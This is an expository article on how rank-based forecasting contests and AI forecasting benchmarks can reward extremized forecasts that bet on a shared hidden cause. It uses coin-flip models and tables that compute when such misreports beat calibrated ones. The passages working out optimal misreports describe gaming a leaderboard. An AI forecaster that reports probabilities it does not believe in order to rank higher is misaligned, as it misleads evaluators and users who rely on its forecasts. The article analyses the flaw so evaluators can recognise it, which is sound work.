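# Betting on Shared Hidden Causes: How Forecasting Contests and AI Benchmarks Can Reward Extreme, Correlated Predictions

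## Scores, rankings and questions that share a hidden cause

Entrants in a forecasting contest estimate the probability of future events, such as a certain bill passing this year or a certain company selling shares to the public. Once the outcomes are known, the organizers score every forecast and rank the entrants. People have competed in this way for years. More recently, AI systems have joined them, mostly programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Researchers have set up benchmarks, which are standing sets of questions with a public ranking, to find out which system predicts best.

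Such a ranking can go wrong when many of the questions depend on one event that nobody can yet call, such as a presidential election. An entrant who answers all of them as though the election had already gone one way will score worse, on average, than an entrant who gives the right probabilities, but may well have a better chance of finishing first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) raised this as a problem for AI benchmarks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

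### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast for a yes-or-no question is the chance the forecaster gives to yes, as a number between 0 and 1. A single outcome is poor evidence of a forecast's quality, since a forecaster who gives rain a chance of 0.8 expects a dry day one time in five. So organizers use a scoring rule, a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into points, and add or average the points over many questions.

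The Brier score, developed in weather forecasting in 1950, is $(p-y)^2$, the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$. The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. The forecaster who said 0.8 gets 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always gets 0.25.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. With natural logarithms, the 0.8 forecast earns −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who was certain and wrong gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but survivable, and a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can repair. (Some writers flip the sign of the log score and treat it as a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025),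 in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, do so, and note that the literature contains both conventions.)

Both rules are proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than report what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose she believes the chance of yes is $q$ and reports $p$. Her expected score is

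$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

She can't change the term $q(1-q)$, which reflects how uncertain the question is. The other term is the square of her misreport, and it is zero only when $p=q$. If she believes 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one believes, which forecasters call extremizing, therefore worsens the expected score by a definite amount. The log score also penalizes extremizing, but by a different amount. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9.

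Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the correct side of 0.5, is not a proper scoring rule. It gives a forecast of 0.51 the same credit as one of 0.99, so it gives forecasters no reason to report which one they believe. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but advise against using it as the main measure.

People often confuse calibration with a good score. A forecaster is usually called calibrated if about 30 percent of the questions to which she gave roughly 30 percent turned out yes, and likewise for every other figure. She can pass this test while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions of the form "Will Cardinal X become Pope?" A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the hundred becomes Pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10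 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5 percent to everybody else. Her calibration is worse, because 20 percent of her front-runners won, but her forecast is more useful and her average Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### A good score and first place

Properness is a fact about expected scores, and it protects honesty only for people who care about expected scores. Most contests reward something else.

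In a hypothetical contest with eleven entrants, ten are steady forecasters whose average Brier scores all land very close to 0.20 whatever happens. The eleventh makes riskier forecasts that score 0.10 in half of the possible futures and 0.40 in the other half. That entrant's expected score is 0.25, the worst in the field, but it comes first half the time. The ten steady forecasters share the remaining half, so each has about a 5 percent chance of winning. If only first place wins a prize, the entrant with the worst expected score has by far the best chance of winning it.

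Maximizing expected score can call for different forecasts than maximizing the chance of finishing first. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest forecasts are best for the first goal, but not for the second.

Many people have the latter goal. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) observes that hardly anyone outside experimental laboratories pays forecasters according to their scores. Organizers prefer prizes for the top ranks, partly because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay out than many small ones. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world affairs, gave its top 2 percent the title of "superforecaster" and paid their travel to a conference. Netflix offered a million dollars to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate films. Recruiters use the rankings on Kaggle, a site for machine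 learning competitions, to decide whom to hire. Contests, including the Good Judgment Project, commonly use the highest-score-wins rule, under which organizers add up each entrant's scores and the entrant with the best total wins.

AI developers now face similar incentives. They can enter automated forecasters, or bots, in tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose *FutureEval* (2026) puts the prize money at $175,000 a year. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the outside developers among the entrants competed for $50,000. Metaculus ranked the bots by the sum of their scores, and the winner's total was less than 3 percent above the runner-up's. It chose sums over averages so that a bot could not reach the top through good luck on a handful of questions. That is a reasonable precaution, but it does not protect against good luck on a single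 event that affects many questions.

Rank can matter to teams even without prize money. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, has a public leaderboard. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe how the institute opened it to outside teams and challenged them to beat the superforecasters using any tools they liked. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Companies also advertise good results, as the developer Lightning Rod did in its post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Rank is therefore worth something to these teams, though this isn't evidence that any of them distorted its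 forecasts to gain a place.

The Metaculus tournaments and ForecastBench are live tests. Systems forecast future events, and the organizers score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. In a backtest, a system forecasts as if from a past date, and the testers already know the outcomes. This gives results immediately, but it works only if the system has no information from after that date.

### One election, many questions

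Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that forecasts American politics and economics in 2025 from the vantage point of September 2024. The presidential election of November 2024 falls in between, and in September nobody could confidently predict the winner. On September 5, the polling analyst Nate Silver's model gave Donald Trump a 58.2 percent chance and Kamala Harris 41.6 percent, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Later that month, a rival model in 538's *This could be the closest presidential election since 1876* gave Harris a 57 in 100 chance and Trump 42. Both forecasters described the race as a toss-up, so 50-50 is a fair approximation.

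The election is a shared latent event. It is latent, or hidden, because its outcome is unknown when the forecaster answers, and shared because it influences the answers to many questions.

One of the questions Paleka and colleagues mention is whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. Ordinary repayment had formally restarted in October 2023, but the government had not pursued borrowers in default since March 2020, and the Biden administration had kept that pause in place. Read the question as being about those defaulted loans. A forecaster might reason that collections would probably restart under a Republican president, with a chance of 0.8, and probably not under a Democratic one, with a chance of 0.3. (These figures are only for illustration.) Each of them is a conditional probability: the probability of an answer given one particular outcome of the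 latent event. The marginal probability is what remains after averaging over the ways the election could go, each weighted by its own chance:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55.$$

Another question might be whether the United States would begin to leave the Paris climate agreement in 2025. If the conditional probabilities are 0.9 under a Republican and 0.02 under a Democrat, the marginal probability is 0.46. The two marginals, 0.55 and 0.46, are both close to one half and don't show that the two answers will probably be the same. To express that, a forecaster needs a joint forecast, which gives a probability for each combination of answers. The table below assumes that the election is the only link between the two questions, and compares the joint forecast with the result of multiplying the marginals as if the questions were independent.

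| Loan collections resume? | Paris withdrawal begins? | Joint forecast | Treating the questions as unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 19% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 21% |
| No | No | 35% | 24% |

Contests usually ask for the marginals alone, so this information never reaches the organizers.

Working through the branches in this way isn't trivial for a machine. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. He also warns against reading a conditional probability as a claim about cause. If the economy tends to be bad after Democrats win, that may be because a bad economy helped them win. This distinction matters a great deal to anyone choosing a policy but hardly at all to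 a contestant, because a correct bet on the election improves their score across the linked questions whether the election caused the answers or was only correlated with them.

From here on, a calibrated forecaster is one who reports the correct marginal probability on every question, which is a stricter requirement than the test the uninformed conclave forecaster passed. On the student loan question, a calibrated forecaster answers 0.55. A committed forecaster picks a winner of the election and answers as if the result were already in, giving 0.8 after picking the Republican or 0.3 after picking the Democrat. Their expected Brier scores on this question, where lower is better, are as follows.

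| Forecaster | Report | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Committed to a Republican win | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Committed to a Democratic win | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score, as it must under a proper scoring rule. But the columns for each winner show that, whoever wins the election, one of the committed forecasters has a higher expected score than the calibrated one. On a single question, that advantage is small compared with ordinary luck. When a few hundred questions depend on the same election, the small advantages all go to the same forecaster and add up.

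Trump won. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) announced on April 21 that it would resume collecting on defaulted loans on May 5, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Education resumes student loan collections on defaulted loans* (2025) confirms that it did. The forecaster who said 0.8 would have scored 0.04 and the calibrated one 0.20. The first forecaster would have done better because of a lucky guess about a coin-flip election, without understanding student loans any better, and the scores alone don't show whether luck or understanding produced the gap.

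### Where the argument about AI came from

Paleka and colleagues posted *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* on May 31, 2025, and it later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The paper mainly challenges the claim, fairly new at the time, that language models could forecast as well as people. Much of it deals with backtests in which knowledge of the future leaks into the test. The betting problem is one of several other reasons it gives for doubting that a high benchmark ranking means real-world skill.

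Paleka and colleagues didn't present the underlying idea as new. Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen had described in 2021 how human contests can reward entrants for departing from their honest beliefs. Paleka and colleagues applied the idea to AI benchmarks and added a small coin-flip model of the latent event. They also pointed out that when testers compare many models with different leanings, the top model probably ranks first partly because its overconfident predictions happened to be right.

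They acknowledged that they had no proof that the flaws they described had inflated any published result. They also said it was unclear whether language models at the time made consistent bets of this kind, since the models' answers to related questions were often inconsistent. The systems have since become much better forecasters. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that they equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters led the best bots in the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance.

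## How a bet on the hidden cause beats a calibrated forecast

Real questions depend on an election to different degrees, and on other things too, so we can't use the election example to work out how often a committed forecaster would come first. In an appendix, Paleka and colleagues built a simpler model from coin flips, which lets us calculate exact chances of winning.

### One hidden coin, three forecasters

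Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. Its result, Z, is the shared latent event and represents the election. The questions are N further coin flips, each with a 2/3 chance of landing heads if Z = 1 and a 1/3 chance if Z = 0. Given Z, the flips are independent.

The forecasters know these rules but not the value of Z. The marginal probability of heads on any flip is 1/2, so the calibrated forecaster says 1/2 every time. The other two entrants are committed forecasters. The heads bettor acts as though Z = 1 and always says 2/3, and the tails bettor acts as though Z = 0 and always says 1/3. The contest adds up each forecaster's log scores, and the highest total wins.

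If a flip lands heads with probability $p$ and a forecaster says $r$, the expected log score is $p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r)$. A committed forecaster who has guessed Z correctly can expect

$$\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\ln\tfrac13 \approx -0.64$$

per flip. One who has guessed wrong can expect

$$\tfrac13\ln\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\ln\tfrac13 \approx -0.87.$$

The calibrated forecaster gets $\ln\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ on every flip, whether it lands heads or tails.

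| Forecaster | Always says | If Z = 1 | If Z = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bettor | 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Tails bettor | 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Calibrated | 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The bet has a worse expected score than the calibrated forecast. It scores about 0.06 better per flip when it is right and about 0.17 worse when it is wrong, and the two outcomes are equally likely. But whichever value Z takes, the calibrated forecaster finishes second, which earns nothing if only first place is rewarded.

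### Who finishes first

Luck in the flips can overturn a small expected lead. Paleka and colleagues argue from the law of large numbers that the forecaster with the highest expected score will very probably win if N is large enough, but they don't work out how large N has to be. That takes just a little arithmetic, because the ranking depends only on the share of flips that land heads.

The heads bettor scores $\ln\tfrac43 \approx 0.288$ more than the calibrated forecaster on each head and $\ln\tfrac32 \approx 0.405$ less on each tail, so the bettor finishes ahead if the share of heads is above about 0.585. By symmetry, the tails bettor beats the calibrated forecaster if the share of heads is below about 0.415, and the calibrated forecaster wins only if the share is between these two values.

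With ten flips, that means exactly five heads. For either value of Z, the chance of this is $252 \times (2/3)^5 \times (1/3)^5$, or about 14 percent. The table below repeats the calculation for longer contests, using binomial probabilities. The last column is for the same three entrants forecasting N fair coins with no hidden cause.

| Flips | Heads that let the calibrated forecaster win | Chance with the hidden coin | Chance with independent fair coins |
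|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 20 | 9 to 11 | 18% | 50% |
| 50 | 21 to 29 | 13% | 80% |
| 100 | 42 to 58 | 4% | 91% |
| 200 | 84 to 116 | less than 1% | 98% |

(The small rise from 14 to 18 percent is an accident of whole numbers. Only one count of heads falls in the winning range with ten flips, and three do with twenty.)

With 100 linked flips, the calibrated forecaster wins 4 percent of the time and the two bettors win about 48 percent each, although each bettor has a worse expected score than the forecaster.

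The result doesn't depend on using the log score. Under the Brier score, the boundaries move to 0.417 and 0.583, but every row of the table stays the same. If a forecaster gives every flip the same probability $r$, and the share of heads is $h$, the average Brier score is $(r-h)^2 + h(1-h)$. The second term is the same for everybody, so the forecaster whose $r$ is closest to $h$ wins.

This also explains why additional questions have opposite effects in the last two columns. As N grows, the share of heads tends to get closer to the probability that governs the flips. It typically deviates by about 0.15 with ten flips and 0.05 with 100. For independent fair coins, that probability is 0.5, in the middle of the range where the calibrated forecaster wins, so additional questions make an upset less likely. For the linked flips, it is either 2/3 or 1/3, depending on Z. Both values lie outside that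 range, and one of the bettors assumed the correct value of Z from the start. The calibrated forecaster can still win the linked contest if the flips are noisy enough to conceal Z, but this becomes less likely as questions are added.

Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) described nearly the same model two years earlier in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. They remark that a perfect forecaster who says 1/2 will "always look worse" than two competitors who commit to the two extremes, but this is true only for long contests. In their version, the calibrated forecaster would win about 22 percent of the time with ten flips and about half a percent of the time with 100.

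This can happen even when the questions seem only weakly linked. Two flips in the Paleka model agree 5/9 of the time, against 1/2 for unrelated coins, which is a correlation of only 1/9. Someone who checked the questions in pairs could easily treat them as independent. With a weaker cause, it mostly just takes more questions for one of the two bettors to reliably beat the calibrated forecaster. If Z moved each flip's probability only to 0.55 or 0.45, and the two bettors gave those numbers, the calibrated forecaster would win about 24 percent of the time with 100 questions and about 5 percent with 1,100. Adding questions averages away only the luck that differs between questions. The luck of having guessed Z is the same on every question, so 100 linked flips give much less evidence about skill than 100 independent ones.

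### How far to bet

The two bettors in the model forecast 2/3 and 1/3. If everyone else is honest, the bettors don't need to be nearly that extreme.

Suppose nine rivals all say 0.5 on 100 linked flips. A tenth entrant who also says 0.5 ties with them and has a 10 percent chance of the prize. If she instead says 0.51 on every flip, she wins whenever at least 51 flips land heads, which happens almost exactly half the time. This lowers her expected log score by 0.0002 per flip, about a three-hundredth of the reduction from saying 2/3. Even with ten flips, she would win 43 percent of the time.

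In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the same jump in a contest with a single numerical question. The experts' predictions cluster in the middle, and the outcome will probably fall well to one side of the cluster. An expert who moves their prediction just beyond all the others on one side raises their chance of winning to nearly 50 percent.

The hidden cause matters for the next step, but this first one doesn't require it. With 100 independent fair coins, an entrant who forecasts 0.51 on every coin against nine rivals at 0.5 would still win about 46 percent of the time, because anyone who departs from a crowd of identical forecasts beats them all whenever the results lean her way.

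If one entrant forecasts 0.51, another can forecast 0.52 and take nearly all of the first entrant's wins, and a third can then forecast 0.53. With the hidden coin, the share of heads is near 2/3 in half of all cases, and the entrant with the highest forecast below 2/3 wins nearly all of those cases. Each entrant therefore has a reason to go slightly higher than the last. With independent coins, the share of heads stays close to 0.5, and it gets closer as the number of questions grows. With 10,000 questions, it seldom differs from 0.5 by more than 0.01, so a forecast of 0.55 is outside the range of likely outcomes.

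In the linked contest, competition pushes forecasts out to the conditional probability, which is 2/3 for entrants who bet on heads and 1/3 for those who bet on tails. Going further is a mistake if the number of flips, N, is large. Suppose one entrant says 0.70, a rival says 2/3, and Z = 1, so the bet on heads was right. The entrant at 0.70 beats the rival only if the share of heads is above roughly 0.683. The chance of that is about 35 percent with 100 flips, 13 percent with 1,000 and one in 5,000 with 10,000. Stopping short of 2/3 is also a mistake, since in the same case an entrant at 0.60 loses to the rival about 75 percent of the time with 100 flips and about 99 percent with 1,000.

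If several entrants all forecast exactly 2/3, one of them can again shift slightly and win about half of the cases in which Z = 1, so forecasts don't settle exactly there. But with a fixed number of entrants, the useful shifts shrink as N grows, because the share of heads stays closer to 2/3. Forecasts therefore cluster around the conditional probability, more tightly in longer contests.

A recent theorem seems to contradict this. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove that the forecasts in a sufficiently crowded contest are all 0 or 1 in equilibrium, meaning when no entrant could improve her chance of winning by changing only her own forecast. They assume that all entrants hold the same correct beliefs and that the best Brier score wins. Let $n$ be the number of entrants and $p_0$ the probability of the least likely complete list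 of outcomes. If $n$ is greater than $1/p_0$, the result holds for every equilibrium in which no entrant chooses her forecast at random.

The proof starts from the fact that the entrants' chances of winning add up to 1, so at least one entrant has a chance of $1/n$ or less. Suppose nobody has submitted a particular complete list of outcomes, such as heads on the first flip, tails on the second and so on, as a string of ones and zeros. That entrant could switch to this list and win whenever it came true, which happens with probability at least $p_0$. Since $p_0$ is greater than $1/n$, she would gain by switching, so in equilibrium at least one entrant has submitted each possible list. Somebody therefore always has a perfect score, and an entrant with a moderate forecast can't win.

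The theorem requires an enormous number of entrants. In the coin model with ten flips, the least likely lists are those with five heads, each with probability 32/59,049, so the contest would need more than 1,845 entrants. With 100 flips, it would need more than $10^{32}$. The spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had fewer bots than questions. Frongillo and colleagues leave contests with fewer entrants as an open problem and suspect that less extreme forecasts may do better in them. When a contest has far too many questions for anyone to cover by guessing whole lists, the conditional probability better predicts where the forecasts end up.

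### Taking the model apart

In the coin model, the calibrated forecaster has a poor chance of winning because one cause affects many questions, some rivals have committed to each side of it, and the prize is for rank. Removing any one of these conditions changes the result, but does not always make honest forecasting the best strategy.

Without the hidden cause, the calibrated forecaster's chance rises from 4 percent to 91 percent with 100 flips, as the table shows. This fits an old belief that entrants in forecasting contests do best by being more or less honest if there are enough events. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) call this belief folklore in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*.

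Gambling can beat honest forecasting in a short contest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of ten unrelated yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. Ten forecasters were skilled and honest, ten were equally skilled but shifted their probabilities slightly toward 0 or 1, and ten were unskilled. Another five were skilled but gambled. Each gambler took the question whose probability was closest to 50 percent and changed that forecast at random to 0 or 1. The gamblers finished in the top five most often. The skilled, honest forecasters did so least often, behind even the unskilled group, some of whom got lucky.

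Sempere and Lawsen also simulated questions with numerical answers. In a tournament of five such questions, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly against 30 opponents finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3 percent. Beyond roughly ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. So when questions are unrelated, gambling is mainly a problem in small question sets, and adding questions is the right fix.

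Independence removes the reason for large, coordinated bets on a hidden cause but leaves other reasons for misreporting. Monroe and colleagues found that the folklore can fail however many independent events there are, because a forecaster who is far ahead gains by hedging toward her weaker rivals. Her misreports are more moderate than her beliefs, rather than more extreme, and depend on what the other entrants do.

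Some contests fall between full independence and a single common cause because their questions come in groups. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues consider events in separate blocks, with perfect correlation inside each block. A hundred questions in blocks of ten then amount to ten independent questions, and a hundred in one block amount to a single question. In the single-question case, they note that a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5, and knows that rivals have reported 0.1 and 0.9, would be foolish to report 0.5, because one of the rivals is certain to be closer to the outcome.

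Both that example and the coin model have a rival on each side of the calibrated forecaster. If the tails bettor does not enter, the heads bettor still wins when the share of heads is above 0.585, but the calibrated forecaster wins when it is below that. The calibrated forecaster's chance of first place is then 57 percent with ten flips and 52 percent with 100, and it approaches one half as N grows. When Z = 0, the calibrated forecaster has the answer nearest to 1/3, so it wins without betting on Z.

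Reducing a calibrated forecaster's chance of winning to 4 percent takes two reckless opponents, one on each side. A single bettor still wins nearly half the time with forecasts that are worse on average, and the damage to honest entrants is greater when there are several of them. If nine calibrated forecasters face one heads bettor over 100 flips, the bettor wins 48 percent of the time and each of the nine wins about 6 percent. A lone calibrated forecaster who knew about the bettor would move away from 0.5, because forecasting 0.66 against a rival at 2/3 would win about 74 percent of the time over 100 flips.

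If the organizers paid entrants according to their scores instead of their rank, nobody would have a reason to bet on the hidden cause. A lottery in which better forecasts have a better chance of winning can have a similar effect, but Witkowski and colleagues' version for several independent events guarantees honest forecasts only when forecasters would learn nothing about one event from the outcome of another. The coin flips violate that condition because each head is evidence about Z, and therefore about the other flips.

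A bet on the hidden cause can win even when the scoring removes the noise in individual outcomes. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this noise spoils the incentives in ordinary contests. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium if the organizers can score forecasts against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. But their proof assumes that the questions are independent, which the flips in the coin model are not. Once Z = 1, the true probability of heads is 2/3 on every flip. Scoring against 2/3 would remove all the noise in the individual flips, and the heads bettor would be certain to win. To favor the calibrated forecaster, the organizers would have to score against 1/2, the probability of heads before the hidden coin was tossed, and nobody can recover that from a single set of outcomes.

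### Which outcome to bet on

In the coin model, the two bets are equally good. With real events, one outcome is usually more likely, and an entrant who cares only about winning would ordinarily bet on it. Paleka and colleagues add in a footnote that the entrant might prefer the outcome that leaves less uncertainty in the remaining questions, because those questions would be easier to predict if it came true.

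Suppose fifty questions depend on whether a bill passes, and the bill has a 50% chance of passing. Each question will resolve yes with probability 0.9 if the bill passes and 0.5 if it fails, so the calibrated forecast is 0.7. An entrant who bets on passage forecasts 0.9 and expects a log score of −0.33 per question if the bill passes. An entrant who bets on failure forecasts 0.5 and scores −0.69 per question whether or not the bill passes.

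How much this matters depends on what the entrant is trying to beat. Against a calibrated rival answering the same questions, the bet on passage wins about 98 percent of the time if the bill passes, and the bet on failure wins about 94 percent of the time if it fails. The difference is small because the rival also scores better in the more predictable world. Suppose instead that the entrant needs to reach a fixed average score, such as −0.40. If the bill fails, no one can expect to do better than −0.69. If it passes, the calibrated forecaster can expect only −0.44, which also falls short. Betting on passage is the entrant's only good chance of reaching the target, and would still be if the bill had only a 40 percent chance of passing.

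## How the other entries change the best entry

An entrant who wants to finish first has to consider the other entries as well as the events. If a rival changes their forecast or ten more people join the contest, her best forecast can change completely, even though her beliefs about the events haven't.

### Two forecasters and one event

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and a single event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. With only one event, the forecaster whose report is closer to the outcome wins. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20 percent likely. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80 percent likely. Raising her forecast by slightly more than 0.1 therefore quadruples her estimated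 chance of winning.

To do this she has to know or guess what her rival will report, and the rival can use the same strategy against her. If each keeps raising their report above the other's, both end up at 1, even though neither considers the event certain. If a coin toss breaks the tie, each has an even chance of winning. Neither then wants to lower their report, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen.

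Most forecasters presumably care about accuracy as well as rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied people who care about both. In their model, a forecaster's utility is a mixture of a payment under a proper scoring rule and a bonus for being the best, and a parameter sets the balance between the two. A simple version is

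$$U = (1-w)\,S + w\,B.$$

Here $S$ is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better, and $B$ is 1 if she comes first and 0 if she doesn't. The weight $w$ runs from 0, for someone who cares only about her score, to 1, for someone who cares only about winning.

Lichtendahl and Winkler found that a forecaster who wants to beat another one should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Even a slight interest in winning can make this worthwhile. In the example above, reporting 0.91 instead of 0.8 lowers the first forecaster's expected score by about 0.012, the square of the misreport, and raises her chance of coming first by 0.6. She gains from exaggerating if $w$ is above roughly 0.02.

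This makes extreme forecasts harder to interpret. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a well-calibrated forecaster who exaggerates to win will look overconfident. People who use her forecasts to make decisions can correct for the exaggeration only if they have some idea of how she is competing.

### Crowded bets

In a contest with many entrants, the number making nearly the same forecast also matters. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes a contest in which a very large number of people each predict a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and the closest prediction wins. All the entrants start from the same public estimate. Each also has a private signal, a noisy piece of information about the answer that the others don't have. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two.

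In this contest, the value of submitting the forecast $c$ after seeing the signal $s$ is

$$\frac{q(c\mid s)}{g(c\mid c)}.$$

The numerator is how likely the entrant thinks $c$ is to be the answer. The denominator is the density of entrants who will have submitted $c$ if $c$ is the answer. She would have to share the prize with them.

Suppose everyone else is honest. Her own honest forecast is at the peak of the numerator, where the curve is flat, so a small step in either direction barely lowers the numerator. The other forecasts cluster around the public estimate, so a small step away from that estimate noticeably lowers the denominator, which is the number of people she would share with. She therefore does better by exaggerating her private signal.

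In equilibrium everybody exaggerates. Let $\nu$ be the precision of the public information and $\tau$ the precision of each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. An honest forecaster gives her signal the weight $\tau/(\tau+\nu)$. In the contest she gives it the larger weight

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau}{2\nu}.$$

If the two sources are equally precise, the honest weight on the private signal is 0.5 and the contest weight is about 0.62. If the public estimate of growth is 2 percent and an entrant's private signal is 4 percent, the entrant's honest prediction would be 3 percent, but the entrant submits about 3.24 percent.

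Entrants exaggerate because the others cluster around public information. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest forecasting is an equilibrium when there is no public information. They also consider forecasters who are not in a contest but want clients to think them well informed. These forecasters gain by shading toward the public estimate if clients take forecasts at face value. A well-informed person's signal would have been close to the truth, and a forecaster's best guess at the truth lies between her own signal and the public estimate, so she pretends that this guess was her signal.

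Entrants in their contest predict single numbers rather than probabilities. An entrant facing honest rivals still has an incentive to exaggerate when the contest covers several quantities, or when one unpredictable shock affects everyone's errors. If entrants have no private information, they choose their forecasts at random, and in a very large contest the distribution of forecasts matches the probability distribution of the outcomes.

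By the same reasoning, when entrants bet on a shared latent event, each entrant's chance of winning is roughly the chance that her bet is right, divided by the number of entries that made the same bet. This assumes that there are enough linked questions that the winner almost always comes from the correct side, and that the entries on each side are otherwise about equally good.

Suppose a Republican has a 70 percent chance of winning an election, and ten entrants in a forecasting contest have each already picked a side. The table shows an eleventh entrant's chance of winning the contest.

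| Rivals betting on the Republican | Rivals betting on the Democrat | Her chance if she bets on the Republican | Her chance if she bets on the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 6.4% | 30.0% |

When eight of the ten rivals have backed the favorite, the entrant should still think a Democratic win is unlikely, but the Democrat is the better bet because the field is more lopsided than the odds. If twenty entrants split 14 to 6, in line with the odds, each has a 5 percent chance of winning and nobody gains by switching. An entrant who switched from the Republican to the Democrat would have a 4.3 percent chance, and one who switched the other way would have a 4.7 percent chance. This is a small-scale version of the spread that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe for large contests without private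 information.

In the last row of the table, a calibrated forecast would also win her the contest if the Democrat won the election, so she doesn't have to commit to the Democrat. In the same way, a calibrated forecast beats a lone heads bettor when the hidden coin lands tails. Honest forecasting is the contrarian bet when every other entry has committed to the same side, but it stops working as soon as someone else commits to the other side.

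Experts can also reduce each other's chances of winning when everyone forecasts honestly. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors in estimating probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. Their predictions and scores were almost identical, so as a group they had about the same chance of winning as one of them would have had alone. The less accurate contestants' predictions varied more, and a few happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes.

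On 100 questions that are all true toss-ups, a perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has around a 15 percent chance of beating her. If a hundred such contestants enter, at least one is very likely to beat her. When Aldous removed the very accurate forecasters, so that errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, the better contestants did win more often than the worse ones.

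He cautions that his model treats errors as independent across questions and contestants. Real contestants look at the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Their entries would therefore be spread less evenly than in his simulation, with many close to some outcomes and hardly any close to others.

### Two entries from one team

A team with two entries can cover both outcomes. If eight rivals pick the Republican and two pick the Democrat, one entry on each side gives the team a 17.8 percent chance of winning, compared with 14 percent for two entries on the Republican and 15 percent for two on the Democrat.

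The pair does much better when the rivals haven't committed to a side. In the coin model, a team that enters both the heads bettor and the tails bettor beats a calibrated forecaster 96 percent of the time over 100 linked flips.

The team can win with two entries that are both close to 0.5. If nine honest rivals all predict 0.5, the team could submit one entry with 0.51 for every flip and another with 0.49. The first wins if there are more than 50 heads, and the second wins if there are fewer. The team loses only if exactly 50 flips land heads, which happens about once in 4,500 contests. With 100 independent fair coins, exactly 50 heads is much more common, but the team still wins 92 percent of the time.

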